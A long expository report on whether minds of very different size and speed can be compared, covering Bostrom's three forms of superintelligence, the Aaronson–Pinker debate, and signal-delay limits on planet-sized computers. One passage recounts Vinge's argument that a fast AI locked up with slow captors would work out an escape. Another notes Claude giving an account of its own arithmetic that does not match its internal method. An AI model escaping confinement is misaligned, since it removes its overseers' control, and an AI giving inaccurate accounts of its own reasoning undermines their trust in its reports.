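# Comparing minds of very different size and speed: what can be compared, and what a fair comparison of intelligence requires

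## What the question asks

Comparing minds of very different size and speed is a problem in both the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation. It concerns whether a human mind and a vastly larger or faster one have enough in common to be compared, and what would justify calling one more intelligent.

A machine might have a million times a person's memory and think a million times faster. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons), and that each synapse stores perhaps one byte. On those figures, the person has 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes of memory and the machine has 5 × 10²⁰. The machine would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 32 seconds. If the person took ten seconds to ask it a question, it would have the equivalent of nearly four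 months in that time to consider a reply.

Even here, "a million times" is inexact. Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at 10¹⁷ operations per second if every synaptic signal counts, and at 10¹⁴ if one scales up the roboticist Hans Moravec's figures for the retina. A machine with a million times the larger figure would have a billion times the person's processing power if the smaller one is right.

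### Three questions

People who argue about two minds of very different size and speed tend to confuse three questions: whether any common vocabulary describes both designs, whether one mind ranks above the other in intelligence, and whether the smaller mind can judge either matter. The popular claim that a much larger and faster machine would be to us as we are to ants implies that its design would be alien, that it would rank above us, and that we could not judge either matter. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

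A common description is the least demanding of the three. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, observed that physical law constrains intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology, and sketched the limits on "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of a planet. The essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies one ratio to brains and planets alike, the time a signal takes to travel between parts divided by the time one processing step takes. In a human brain, signals take from a few milliseconds to about 100, and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so the ratio runs from below 1 to about 10. Light takes a little under half a second to cross a sphere with Jupiter's radius, so if the sphere's parts complete a step every microsecond, its ratio is close to 500,000. The ratio describes both objects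 but doesn't show which is more intelligent, since the planet might only be computing digits of pi.

We can also rank minds without being able to describe how they work. A chess player who doesn't know how a program works, and can't follow the reasons for its moves, still learns from losing every game that it plays better than he does. He can judge the result because the rules of chess determine who won. He would find it much harder to judge which of two minds has the wiser view of how to live, because no rules determine that, though there may still be a right answer.

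### Meaningless and presumptuous

Critics make two different complaints about these comparisons. The first is that they are meaningless, because there is no fact that could make them true or false. "The lake is bigger than the mountain" is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies area, height or mass. The writer Kevin Kelly makes this complaint about intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but this ability is only one kind of memory and doesn't establish how intelligent the squirrel is overall.

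To call a comparison presumptuous is to say that the speaker has no claim to know the answer, though there may be one, as when someone who reads no Chinese ranks two Chinese poets. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2012) drew on Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him. On this view, understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes a creature's biology, values and culture. A mind designed by other machines might share even less of ours than the lion does. Shanahan asked whether we can say anything intelligible about such a mind that our own values and concepts do not distort.

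The two complaints conflict, because a claim can be presumptuous only if there is a fact to be known. A critic can therefore make both against the same claim only by treating the charge of presumption as a fallback, arguing that there is no fact and that, if there is one, the claimant doesn't know it. Kelly does roughly this in his essay. He denies that intelligence forms a single dimension, then asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence lies above us, and why humans could not already be at the maximum. That is a fair question about evidence, but it makes sense only if minds can be ranked by intelligence. Kelly sees the difficulty and sets aside his objection to a single dimension while he asks.

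The two charges also call for different replies. Someone accused of talking without meaning has to say which tasks, which humans, how much time and what tools they have in mind. Evidence can't help until they do. Someone accused of presumption needs evidence or a way of checking, which careful definitions can't replace. The charge of presumption can also apply to modest-sounding claims, because "the machine is only a faster human" is as much a claim about the machine as "the machine is beyond us".

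### The main terms

In this report, a "mind" is anything that takes in information, keeps some of it and uses it to pursue goals, whatever it is made of. This definition leaves open whether a mind is conscious. *The Universe of Minds* (2014), a catalogue of conceivable minds, lists both general intelligence without self-awareness and self-awareness without general intelligence, and the definition rules out neither.

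The scale of a mind is how much it has of the things one can count: parts, connections, memory, energy and operations per second. Its architecture is how it is lastingly organised, which includes what its parts are, what each does and how they pass information, but not what it has learned. A chemist and a lawyer know different things but have, on most views, the same architecture. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss an idealised learner that starts with no training. They point out that its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. A finished model has already learned a great deal, so the ideal learner would have to receive the same data before anyone compared the two.

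An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from an input to an output, as in long multiplication. It does not depend on who or what carries it out. We have the whole algorithm for an AI system, which is its code, but nobody has such a description of a human mind. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, because we have the code, the same AI system can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, faster or slower, and can be paused for any length of time.

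A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. The standard model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. In *Genius dogs*, a post to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) observed that any person of normal intelligence could do a Turing machine's work with enough scrap paper, time and patience. He then proposed, half in jest, to do it with poodles. Twenty poodles learn to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough for the machine's elementary operations. Virtual copies of their brains then run on an enormous computer, moving back and forth along a virtual tape that contains the instructions. The copies follow the majority's answer, so one bored dog doesn't cause an error. With a suitable program, perhaps a simulation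 of a human genius's brain, the system produces works of genius. To ask whether this makes the dogs intelligent, or only the system they are part of, is to ask which mind is being compared.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers agree on that much but differ over which humans it must outperform and under what conditions. In 1965, I. J. Good set the bar at any single person, however clever (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). In 1998, Bostrom required it to be much cleverer than the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counted wisdom and skill in dealing with others as well as original scientific work. Genewein and colleagues set a far higher bar, which a machine could fail even if it easily met Good's. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens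 of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less.

### Bostrom's three forms

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom separated three ways in which an intellect could exceed ours. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions, which come to this:

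- A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster, as if a person could finish a year's research in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system; an example would be a research community far larger and better organised than any today.
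- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the thoughts it can have, much as humans are smarter than other animals.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, offers a parallel from baking. A baker can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones. The post argues, however, that the collective form may not be a separate way of being better. A group needs a task that can be divided, and its members have to communicate, so a single mind of comparable speed should do at least as well. Groups do bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

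In 1998, Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His 2014 definition allows for collectives in principle, but existing ones still don't qualify because it requires superiority across many general domains.

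The forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at by itself, but their indirect reach is the same because any of them could eventually produce the others. The opening case specifies the machine's speed and memory but not its quality, and *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. "A million times faster" has a clear meaning, but it does not imply "a million times smarter", which may not have one. Quality can also vary at a fixed speed. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* warns that a machine held to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent. For a similar reason, Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treated runaway growth in speed and runaway growth in intelligence as different events.

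### The main answers

Bostrom opened his post about the poodles by asking whether enough speed alone would turn a human brain into a superintelligence, and whether it would do the same for a dog's. Within ten hours, three replies titled *Re: Genius dogs* had raised many of the points that people still dispute.

One answer is that general minds differ only in speed and memory. On this view, humans are already universal, so a larger mind could not have thoughts that are closed to us in principle. The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson have defended versions of this view.

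Others hold that there are differences of kind. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard he thought, and suggested testing the idea by giving an ordinary person hard Mensa problems and unlimited time. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, distinguished finding good solutions from solving many problems in a given period, and allowed that speed improves only the latter. His example was an uploaded dog that lives for millennia and remains a dog, similar to the sped-up dog that the novelist Vernor Vinge had described. Shanahan defines the successor minds that interest him as ones nobody could reach by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) holds that humans have only a subset of the capabilities a fully general machine would have.

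Others, including Kelly and the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, deny that intelligence has a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find no non-arbitrary way to weight all possible goals and environments to get one number. The Legg–Hutter score, an average of an agent's performance over all computable tasks, is a formal attempt at such a number. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing.

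The remaining answer is that comparison is possible once the resources and conditions are fixed. A person can hold this view and still deny that any single scale exists. Yudkowsky (1997) came close to it in *Re: Genius dogs*, where he replied that everything depends on the definition, since a sped-up brain is superintelligent if intelligence is measured in exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second) but not if it means what he called smartness. Genewein and colleagues ask on what tasks a system is supposed to be superhuman, and compared to which humans. The conditions they set for their team of experts serve as a working answer. They include a cut-off date of 2010 because human performance rises as human tools improve, and without a cut-off the humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by first building one of their own.

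## Speed and size: what changes when a mind is made faster or larger

Speeding up a mind, in the strict sense, means running the same mental process in less outside time and changing nothing else. The faster mind has the same memories, habits and blind spots as the slower one, and arrives at the same thoughts in the same order. Size is harder to define, because nobody can add parts to a mind without deciding what to connect them to.

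### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated speed from other improvements when he argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that such a prisoner would surely work out an escape within a few years of the prisoner's time, or a minute or two of the captors' time. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity".

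"Strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster. Vinge conceded that he couldn't say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. With a millionfold speed-up, those years would pass in under nine hours. By the end, the dog would presumably know its surroundings very well but still not know any arithmetic.

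Speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but does not make its solutions better. In the terms Sandberg applied to his uploaded dog, a speed-up raises quantitative intelligence but not qualitative intelligence.

The dog is a persuasive example because lack of time isn't what keeps dogs from doing arithmetic. Nothing in one dog's life looks like a first step towards it, so further lifetimes would have nothing to build on. People write things down and start from earlier results, so the example doesn't show that a thousand years of human thought would achieve as little. Vinge nevertheless thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person after a few thousand years, and that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks of outside time is equivalent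 to more than 57,000 years of human thought.

Sandberg's distinction is less clear when there is a deadline. A chess program given ten times as long for each move examines more continuations and generally plays better, so a faster computer running the same program under the same time limit finds better solutions as well as more of them. The same is true of any problem for which a mind can generate many candidate solutions and recognise a good one. The distinction holds when the mind would never generate a good solution or would not recognise one, as with a dog and a mathematical proof.

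Vinge sometimes wrote as if greater speed could make a mind different in kind. He noted that people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals. But human thought and natural selection differ in more than speed, so we can't use the comparison to work out what speed does by itself.

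### Einstein a thousand times faster

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, posed a version of Vinge's question that starts from a much better mind than a dog's. He was debating the psychologist Steven Pinker, who held that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he expected almost anyone to accept the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say while thinking a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

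Aaronson assumed that thinking is a kind of computation, in which case the AI could in principle work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He chose a copy of Einstein over a cleverer mind to avoid positing anything that might be impossible. If a simulated Einstein is possible, so is a faster one.

Pinker replied that Einstein was brilliant at particular things but much less impressive on quantum physics. In the early 1950s, Einstein also declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. A machine that made such pronouncements in seconds instead of years would not obviously be superintelligent. Pinker also argued that speed helps little when a search grows exponentially, as a search for scientific theories must. Suppose theories use an alphabet of ten symbols, so that each additional symbol multiplies the number of possible theories by ten. A searcher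 who could check every theory of up to twenty symbols in a lifetime could, at a thousand times the speed, check every theory of up to twenty-three in the same time.

Aaronson objected that this was a different searcher from his, because he had stipulated an AI as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the possible theories and only then sped it up. He is right, but the arithmetic still matters for what the AI does after general relativity. The real Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and in ten years the sped-up AI would have 10,000 years of thought. If each later discovery of similar importance took ten times as much thought as the one before, the AI would make about three more. If each took twice as much, it would make about nine. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. Aaronson allowed that a thousand years might yield little more than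 the historical Einstein produced, but he thought this a radical position that nobody should treat as the default.

Pinker's other objection was that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a rate set by the world, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Aaronson had already granted that his Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to do his experiments. In 1919, three and a half years after Einstein completed general relativity, astronomers observing an eclipse first confirmed that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. The fast Einstein would have experienced that delay as 3,500 years.

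Waiting for experiments limits how much a faster mind can speed up research. If a ten-year research programme consists of nine years of thinking and one of experiments, a thousandfold speed-up reduces the thinking to a little over three days. The experiments still take a year, so the whole programme takes about a tenth as long. Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Where almost all the work is thought, as in pure mathematics, the gain could be close to a thousandfold.

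Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's post, argued that relativity was closer to mathematics. He reckoned that physicists had the theories underlying special relativity by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have discovered it 43 years early. He thought general relativity could have come 53 years early, because the geometry it uses did not depend on experiments. His argument assumes that nothing physicists learned between 1862 and 1905 helped Einstein see which problem was worth his time. Pinker thought that the current state of knowledge does guide research in this way.

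The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also in a comment, replaced Einstein with a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. If this man were sped up a thousandfold, Davis wrote, one would expect thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Yet it seems wrong to call Einstein a thousand times more intelligent than him, and measures such as IQ might show little difference. Davis concluded that speed has little to do with genius of Einstein's sort. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have written the great papers of 1905 within a day and reached general relativity within a week, but doubted that anyone could say how much more he would have achieved.

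These are all appeals to intuition. In *Einstein-Years*, a blog post about the exchange, a theoretical physicist looked for evidence in Einstein's 76-year life. Einstein published his revolutionary papers in one year and general relativity within about a decade, then spent decades on a unified theory without, as far as the physicist knows, any useful progress. The post argues that Einstein's background, temperament and interests suited him to particular problems, and that he stalled because physics eventually stopped offering such problems rather than because of his age. On this view, even the greatest physicist, given a thousand years, would probably stop making useful progress at some point.

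This is evidence from a single life, and it can't show whether Einstein had run out of useful ideas or lacked data that a unified theory needed. The post then defends Aaronson's conclusion with a different case. Many physicists working over a century produced the Standard Model, today's theory of fundamental particles, which Einstein would not have produced alone in a century of thought. An AI that simulated a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over the years, would not stop making progress in the same way, but it would no longer be one mind made faster.

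So a speed-up guarantees only that a mind will work out sooner whatever it would eventually have worked out from the information it has. The fast Einstein would seem extraordinary because he would arrive at general relativity sooner, but the same speed-up gives the dog nothing we would call insight.

### A fast mind in slow surroundings

Even a pure speed-up is hard to arrange, because the mind's surroundings do not speed up with it. To someone thinking a thousand times faster than normal, a three-second remark lasts fifty minutes. In the few milliseconds a brain takes to register a scene, light arrives from everything nearby, which is why a room seems to be present all at once. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), points out that a brain a million times faster would register individual photons instead. Light travels 300 kilometres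 in a millisecond, but only 30 centimetres in a millionth of that time. To give a fast mind ordinary experiences, its makers would have to surround it with an equally fast simulated world, such as the comfortable simulated study Aaronson proposes for his Einstein.

Conversation would still be slow, because the other people could not listen any faster. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compared minds by what he called the embodiment factor, the rate at which a mind computes divided by the rate at which it can communicate. People talk or read at up to about 60 bits per second, which he rounded to 100. He took the brain's computing rate from an estimate of what a full simulation would require, about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives humans a factor of about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second and communicated at about 10⁹ bits per second,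 so its factor was about 10.

The human figure is very uncertain. Bostrom's estimates of the brain's processing power would put it between 10¹² and 10¹⁵, still far above 10. Lawrence argued that a mind with a high factor is locked in. People can share so little of what they think that each has to keep a separate model of the world and of everyone else in it, and they work hard to guess what others mean from a few words or gestures. He presented this partly as speculation about why human intelligence is as it is.

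If a simulated person thinks a thousand times faster but still talks to ordinary people, his embodiment factor (the ratio of computation to communication) rises a thousandfold. He can prepare each sentence for what feels like hours, but he can share an even smaller fraction of his thoughts with his listeners. He would not have this difficulty with other minds running at his speed. A speed-up can therefore change how a mind relates to those around it even when its mental process stays the same.

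### Size against speed

Signals take time to cross a mind, so its size limits how fast it can work as a unit. Dividing the crossing time by the time one step takes gives the number of steps a part must wait for information from the far side.

In a human brain, a fast nerve fibre carries signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal crosses the brain's width of about 15 centimetres in roughly 1.25 milliseconds. A neuron firing 200 times a second fires every 5 milliseconds. The crossing therefore takes about a quarter of the time between firings, and a neuron can receive a message from the opposite side before it next fires.

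A machine the size of the Earth could send signals at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster than signals travel in the brain. Light would still take about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. If the machine's parts ran at 1 gigahertz, or a billion steps a second, the crossing would take about 42 million steps. Neurons would need about two and a half days to complete that many steps. A signal crosses the brain in about a quarter of a step, and for light to cross a 1-gigahertz machine in the same fraction of a step, the machine could be only about 7.5 centimetres wide.

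A neuron's firing interval is not really a clock tick, and other choices of time step and distance give other ratios. In his 1999 paper, Sandberg used a step of one millisecond and a distance of 10 centimetres, and got a ratio of about 1. Such differences matter little compared with a ratio of 42 million.

The machine described at the start, with a million times a person's memory and speed, is a closer case. Its steps would last 5 nanoseconds instead of 5 milliseconds. If its signals travelled at the speed of light, it could be about 37 centimetres wide and a signal would still cross it in a quarter of a step, as in the brain. But if its makers packed its parts no more tightly than a brain's, it would have a million times the volume and be a hundred times as wide, or 15 metres. A signal would then take ten steps to cross it, forty times as many as in the brain. To fit everything into 37 centimetres,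 they would have to pack the memory about 64,000 times more densely.

That may be physically possible. Storing the machine's 5 × 10²⁰ bytes would need a density of about 10¹⁷ bits per cubic centimetre, and Sandberg cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that molecular memory could reach around 5 × 10²¹. This comparison leaves out the space needed for processors, wiring and cooling. Still, a mind a million times larger and faster than ours in these respects is small enough to work as a unit, unlike a planet-sized computer running at a gigahertz.

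Heat also forces a trade-off between size and speed. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a solid ball of processors that can cool only by radiating from its surface. If the processors used quantum-dot logic, a hypothetical low-power technology, the ball could reach a radius of 470 metres before it melted. Running it at 3 per cent of full speed would cut the heat from each cubic metre by a factor of a thousand, so the radius could grow to 470 kilometres.

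The slower ball would perform about 30 million times as many computations per second in total, because its volume would be a billion times greater. It would also be less unified, because its diameter would be a thousand times greater but the distance over which its parts could stay synchronized would be only about thirty times greater. It would therefore contain more than 30,000 times as many regions that can each work as a unit. Pumped coolant would allow larger machines at a given speed, but the pipes would take up space and lengthen the signal paths.

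### Working in parts

There are two ways to build a mind the size of a planet. One is to slow every part until signals have time to cross the whole mind. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a sphere 6,000 kilometres in radius could stay synchronized at 25 cycles a second, which is slower than many neurons fire. The other way is to let small regions run fast on their own and exchange results more slowly, which a very large mind must do if it is also to be fast.

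Sandberg's example, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the Earth's mass. Its switches change state in about a trillionth of a second. To have a ratio of about 1, a region of Zeus can be only 0.3 millimetres across. Sandberg therefore made each such region a semi-independent node, with many links to its neighbours and a few to distant nodes. A message to a distant node takes about 40 billion steps. At the brain's 5 milliseconds per step, that many steps would take more than six years.

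The physical size of a mind matters only in relation to its speed. Chronos, another of Sandberg's inventions, is an ultra-dense sphere 100 kilometres in size that switches on the timescale of nuclear reactions. It is far smaller than Zeus, but its ratio is billions of times higher. A region that could stay in step would be smaller than an atomic nucleus and hold perhaps a few bits, so the nodes of Chronos would be single processors that could not do much thinking on their own.

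Our own brains already divide their work to some extent. Sandberg observed that a human mind acts as a whole only over some hundreds of milliseconds, yet people can react much faster than that. Low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower systems step in when needed. We then feel that we consciously started actions that began before we were aware of them, and we feel like a single mind throughout. Sandberg conjectured that a much larger mind could keep its unity in the same way, with more levels. The top level would be much slower than the bottom one but wouldn't notice it.

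He also calculated that a human-like mind running at ordinary human speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. That is more than twice the Earth's diameter, so a planet-sized mind could talk with us at our pace. Its slowest level might seem rather like a person from the outside, and perhaps to itself, but its smallest regions could go through millions or billions of steps while the whole reached one decision. A human brain has no comparable gap in speed between its neurons and the whole, so nobody could make a very large and very fast mind simply by enlarging a small one.

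A large machine divided into parts need not resemble a crowd of people, however, because its parts could know far more about one another than any two people do. If the brain's memory holds 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes, as Bostrom estimated, a person who could put all of it into words at 60 bits per second would need about two million years to pass it on. At the gigabit rate that Lawrence gave for a computer, the transfer would take 46 days. The parts' knowledge of one another would still be out of date when it arrived, because greater bandwidth does not let signals travel faster than light. A part that could not wait for an update would have to act on its own local model, as people do.

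Vinge guessed in 1993 that a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents. Vinge thought some of the components might be roughly equal to humans. He did not base this guess on signal delays, but they are a reason to expect a large enough mind to have this structure. Such a mind would not necessarily be strongly superhuman, since even a planet-sized mind with fast parts could be badly organised.

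### Larger brains

Animals provide some evidence of what changes as brains get larger. According to Wolfram, the number of neurons rises roughly with an animal's surface area, because a larger body has more sensors. The share of the brain taken up by white matter, the long-distance wiring, rises as a power of the number of neurons. The largest brains are folded, which he says presumably shortens the connections, and animals with smaller brains generally react more quickly. Wolfram doesn't give the exponent or the measurements behind these statements, so they are better evidence of general trends than of precise laws.

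This is the direction one would expect from counting connections. With Bostrom's figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 5,000 synapses each, a neuron can connect directly to at most one in 20 million of the others. If the number of neurons doubled and each still reached the same share of the rest, the brain would need four times as many connections, many of them longer. If each neuron kept only its 5,000 synapses, it would reach half the share it did before. A growing brain therefore has to give more of its space to wiring, become more divided, or do some of both.

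Zeus is an extreme case of the same problem. Sandberg gave each node about 100 links, and only one in a hundred goes to a distant node. Even so, the long links fill some 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. The nodes form a crust 1,350 metres thick on a ball 9,000 kilometres in radius, and almost everything beneath is wiring. If the nodes fill a fixed share of the space, their volume grows with the third power of the radius, but the total volume of the long links grows with the fourth power, because there are more links and each is longer.

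Smaller increases would not force such a change. Wolfram asks what would become possible with 100 trillion neurons, a thousand times as many as we have. At the density of our brains, such a brain would be 1.5 metres wide, ten times the width of ours. Signals travelling at 120 metres per second would cross it in 12.5 milliseconds, or two and a half steps, compared with a quarter of a step in ours. The extra wiring would make it somewhat wider. It would be slower to act as a whole, but it could keep roughly the same plan as our brains, and with faster signals it need not be slower.

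This suits Wolfram's question, because he mostly imagines brains with more neurons and the same basic structure. He argues partly from what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which says that almost any system above a low threshold of complexity can do computations as sophisticated as any other's. If so, a bigger brain would be no better at computation in general, but it could still be better at what brains do, which is to turn large amounts of sensory information into a few decisions.

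The only way to learn the outcome of many processes is to follow every step. Others have regularities that let a brain skip ahead, as when we predict where a ball will land without tracking its atoms. Wolfram calls these regularities pockets of reducibility. He argues that there are endlessly many, that concepts and scientific laws are ways of using them, and that a brain with more capacity could use more of them. This account of how size could matter is coherent, but it rests on his principle, which is a broad hypothesis and not a theorem. It also leaves open how much a given increase in neurons would help.

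Most of his details are conjecture, and he usually marks them with words such as "presumably" or "I suspect". Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he supposes that a bigger brain might handle many more, with simpler grammar as a result. It might hold more than the five to seven items that adults keep in working memory, and so follow more deeply nested sentences. It might reason more easily about operations on operations, or maintain social relationships too complicated for us to follow. He offers no experiment that would establish any of these conjectures. He also suspects that some kinds of abstraction would remain beyond every brain-like system, no matter how large.

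Wolfram's main evidence that size brings new abilities is that artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew. He also compares people, who have perhaps 100 billion neurons and language, with cats, which he says have 100 million or so neurons and no language like ours. But he notes that cats may lack language partly because they cannot speak or type. He adds that some larger animals have bigger brains than ours, as Neanderthals did, and concludes that what matters is brain size relative to the sensory input from the body.

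The networks give better evidence, because people can vary their size deliberately, but the returns diminish. In a 2022 comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that a model ten times larger is usually somewhat better, not ten times better. He added that the cost of training rises with the square of the size, so a model a hundred times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train. This follows from Wolfram's description of training, in which the computation required is roughly the number of connection strengths multiplied by the amount of text, and a larger network can absorb proportionally more text. A larger mind also needs more experience to use its capacity, so when it is compared with a smaller one, the two usually differ in how much they have learned as well as in size.

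Size and speed can sometimes substitute for each other. Wolfram points out that people learned to fly helicopters but never managed quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers took over most of the task, because there were too many things to control at once. He expects that a bigger brain could do better. A human brain that ran a thousand times faster might also manage, by attending to each rotor in turn before the craft had time to tip over. But extra speed would not help with a thought whose parts a mind must hold all at once, unless the mind could write them down.

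## Architecture: at what level of description two minds can share a design

Wolfram intended his larger brain to keep the basic plan of ours, but Sandberg gave the planet-sized Zeus a very different plan because of signal delays. To judge whether a plan has stayed the same, we need to know what it includes. A mind's architecture is its lasting organisation, which is easiest to identify in a language model because people built the model.

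### Design, learning procedure and trained mind

A language model's architecture specifies how many layers of units its network has, how wide the layers are, and which units pass numbers to which. Its learning procedure is a rule for adjusting the strengths of the connections. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the procedure measures how far off the prediction was and shifts every strength slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces the trained model. Before training, the strengths are random and the output is gibberish, although the architecture is already complete.

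Genewein and colleagues would compare their ideal learner with an architecture and its learning procedure by averaging each one's score over a whole lifetime instead of testing it once at the end. The result would still depend on the tasks, because a large network may beat the ideal learner on a particular set of benchmarks and is sure to lose only as the set becomes much broader.

The human counterparts are harder to identify. Genewein and colleagues liken a program's source code to DNA and its memory to a lifetime's experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits. By Bostrom's figures, the brain has 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. That is more than 80,000 synapses per bit, so the genome can't list the brain's connections. It can only hold rules for growing a brain and letting experience adjust it, so it corresponds to an architecture and a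 learning procedure together.

But the genome also carries what natural selection has built up over millions of generations. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, give the example of pigeons, which can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away. They argue that we don't call a particular pigeon intelligent for this, just as we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk, because evolution has given the ability to the whole species. An untrained network starts with random connection strengths and has no such inheritance, so its training has to supply what a person gets from both evolution and childhood. A newborn baby is therefore already well ahead of an untrained network. The baby's architecture is also unfinished, since the brain goes on growing and insulating its connections for about two decades.

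An educated adult is the closest human counterpart to a trained model, but adults rely heavily on knowledge that other people hold. Pothos and Widdows attribute most of humanity's distinctive achievements to such "communities of knowledge", which written language made possible. A model trained on a large part of what people have written has absorbed far more of this shared knowledge than any adult could read.

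The right counterpart therefore depends on the question. A test of which design learns better would have to start with an untrained network and a newborn and give both the same experience, which nobody could do with a child. Comparing a trained model with an adult can show which mind can do more now, but not which has the better design.

Training can also change how a mind is organised. A network's builders may specify dozens of identical layers, and training may then give the layers different jobs. Similarly, learning to read gives a patch of a person's visual cortex the new job of recognising written words. This organisation is part of the trained mind's architecture, even though no builder or gene specified it, because it is not knowledge of any particular subject and stays in place whatever the mind is thinking about. Learning can therefore make the architectures of two minds more alike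 or less alike than they were at first.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that to understand any machine that processes information, we have to describe it at three levels. His example was a cash register. Suppose it adds prices of 36 and 59.

We describe what a machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute, at the top level, which Marr called computational. A cash register adds, and addition suits shopping because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items and returning an item should cancel its price.

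At the middle level, we describe how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it follows. A register that uses decimal digits might add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and then add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. A binary register would follow a similar procedure with different symbols.

At the bottom level, we describe the physical parts. An old cash register turns toothed wheels and a new one switches transistors, but both can follow the same steps, and so can a schoolchild using a brain and a pencil.

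Two systems can do the same task by different steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a version of Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates the rough size of the total, another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

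Architecture doesn't correspond exactly to any one of Marr's levels. A person can add in columns or count on their fingers using the same brain, so an architecture doesn't determine the steps used to solve a problem. But it limits which steps are practical, and it depends on what the physical parts can do.

### Too coarse or too fine

The claim that a human and a much larger mind share a design seems to be either empty or false, depending on how finely we describe them. In a coarse enough description, a dog, a person and a planet-sized computer with goals all take in information, keep some of it and use it to decide what to do. Everything else that counts as a mind does this too, so the claim merely repeats the definition. No two minds share a design if the description is fine enough, since even identical twins have different synapses, and one person's synapses change from day to day.

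The best reply is that a description between these extremes is informative if it predicts something that a description of the task alone does not. It could predict, for example, the errors a system makes, how the system learns, or what it loses when part of it is damaged.

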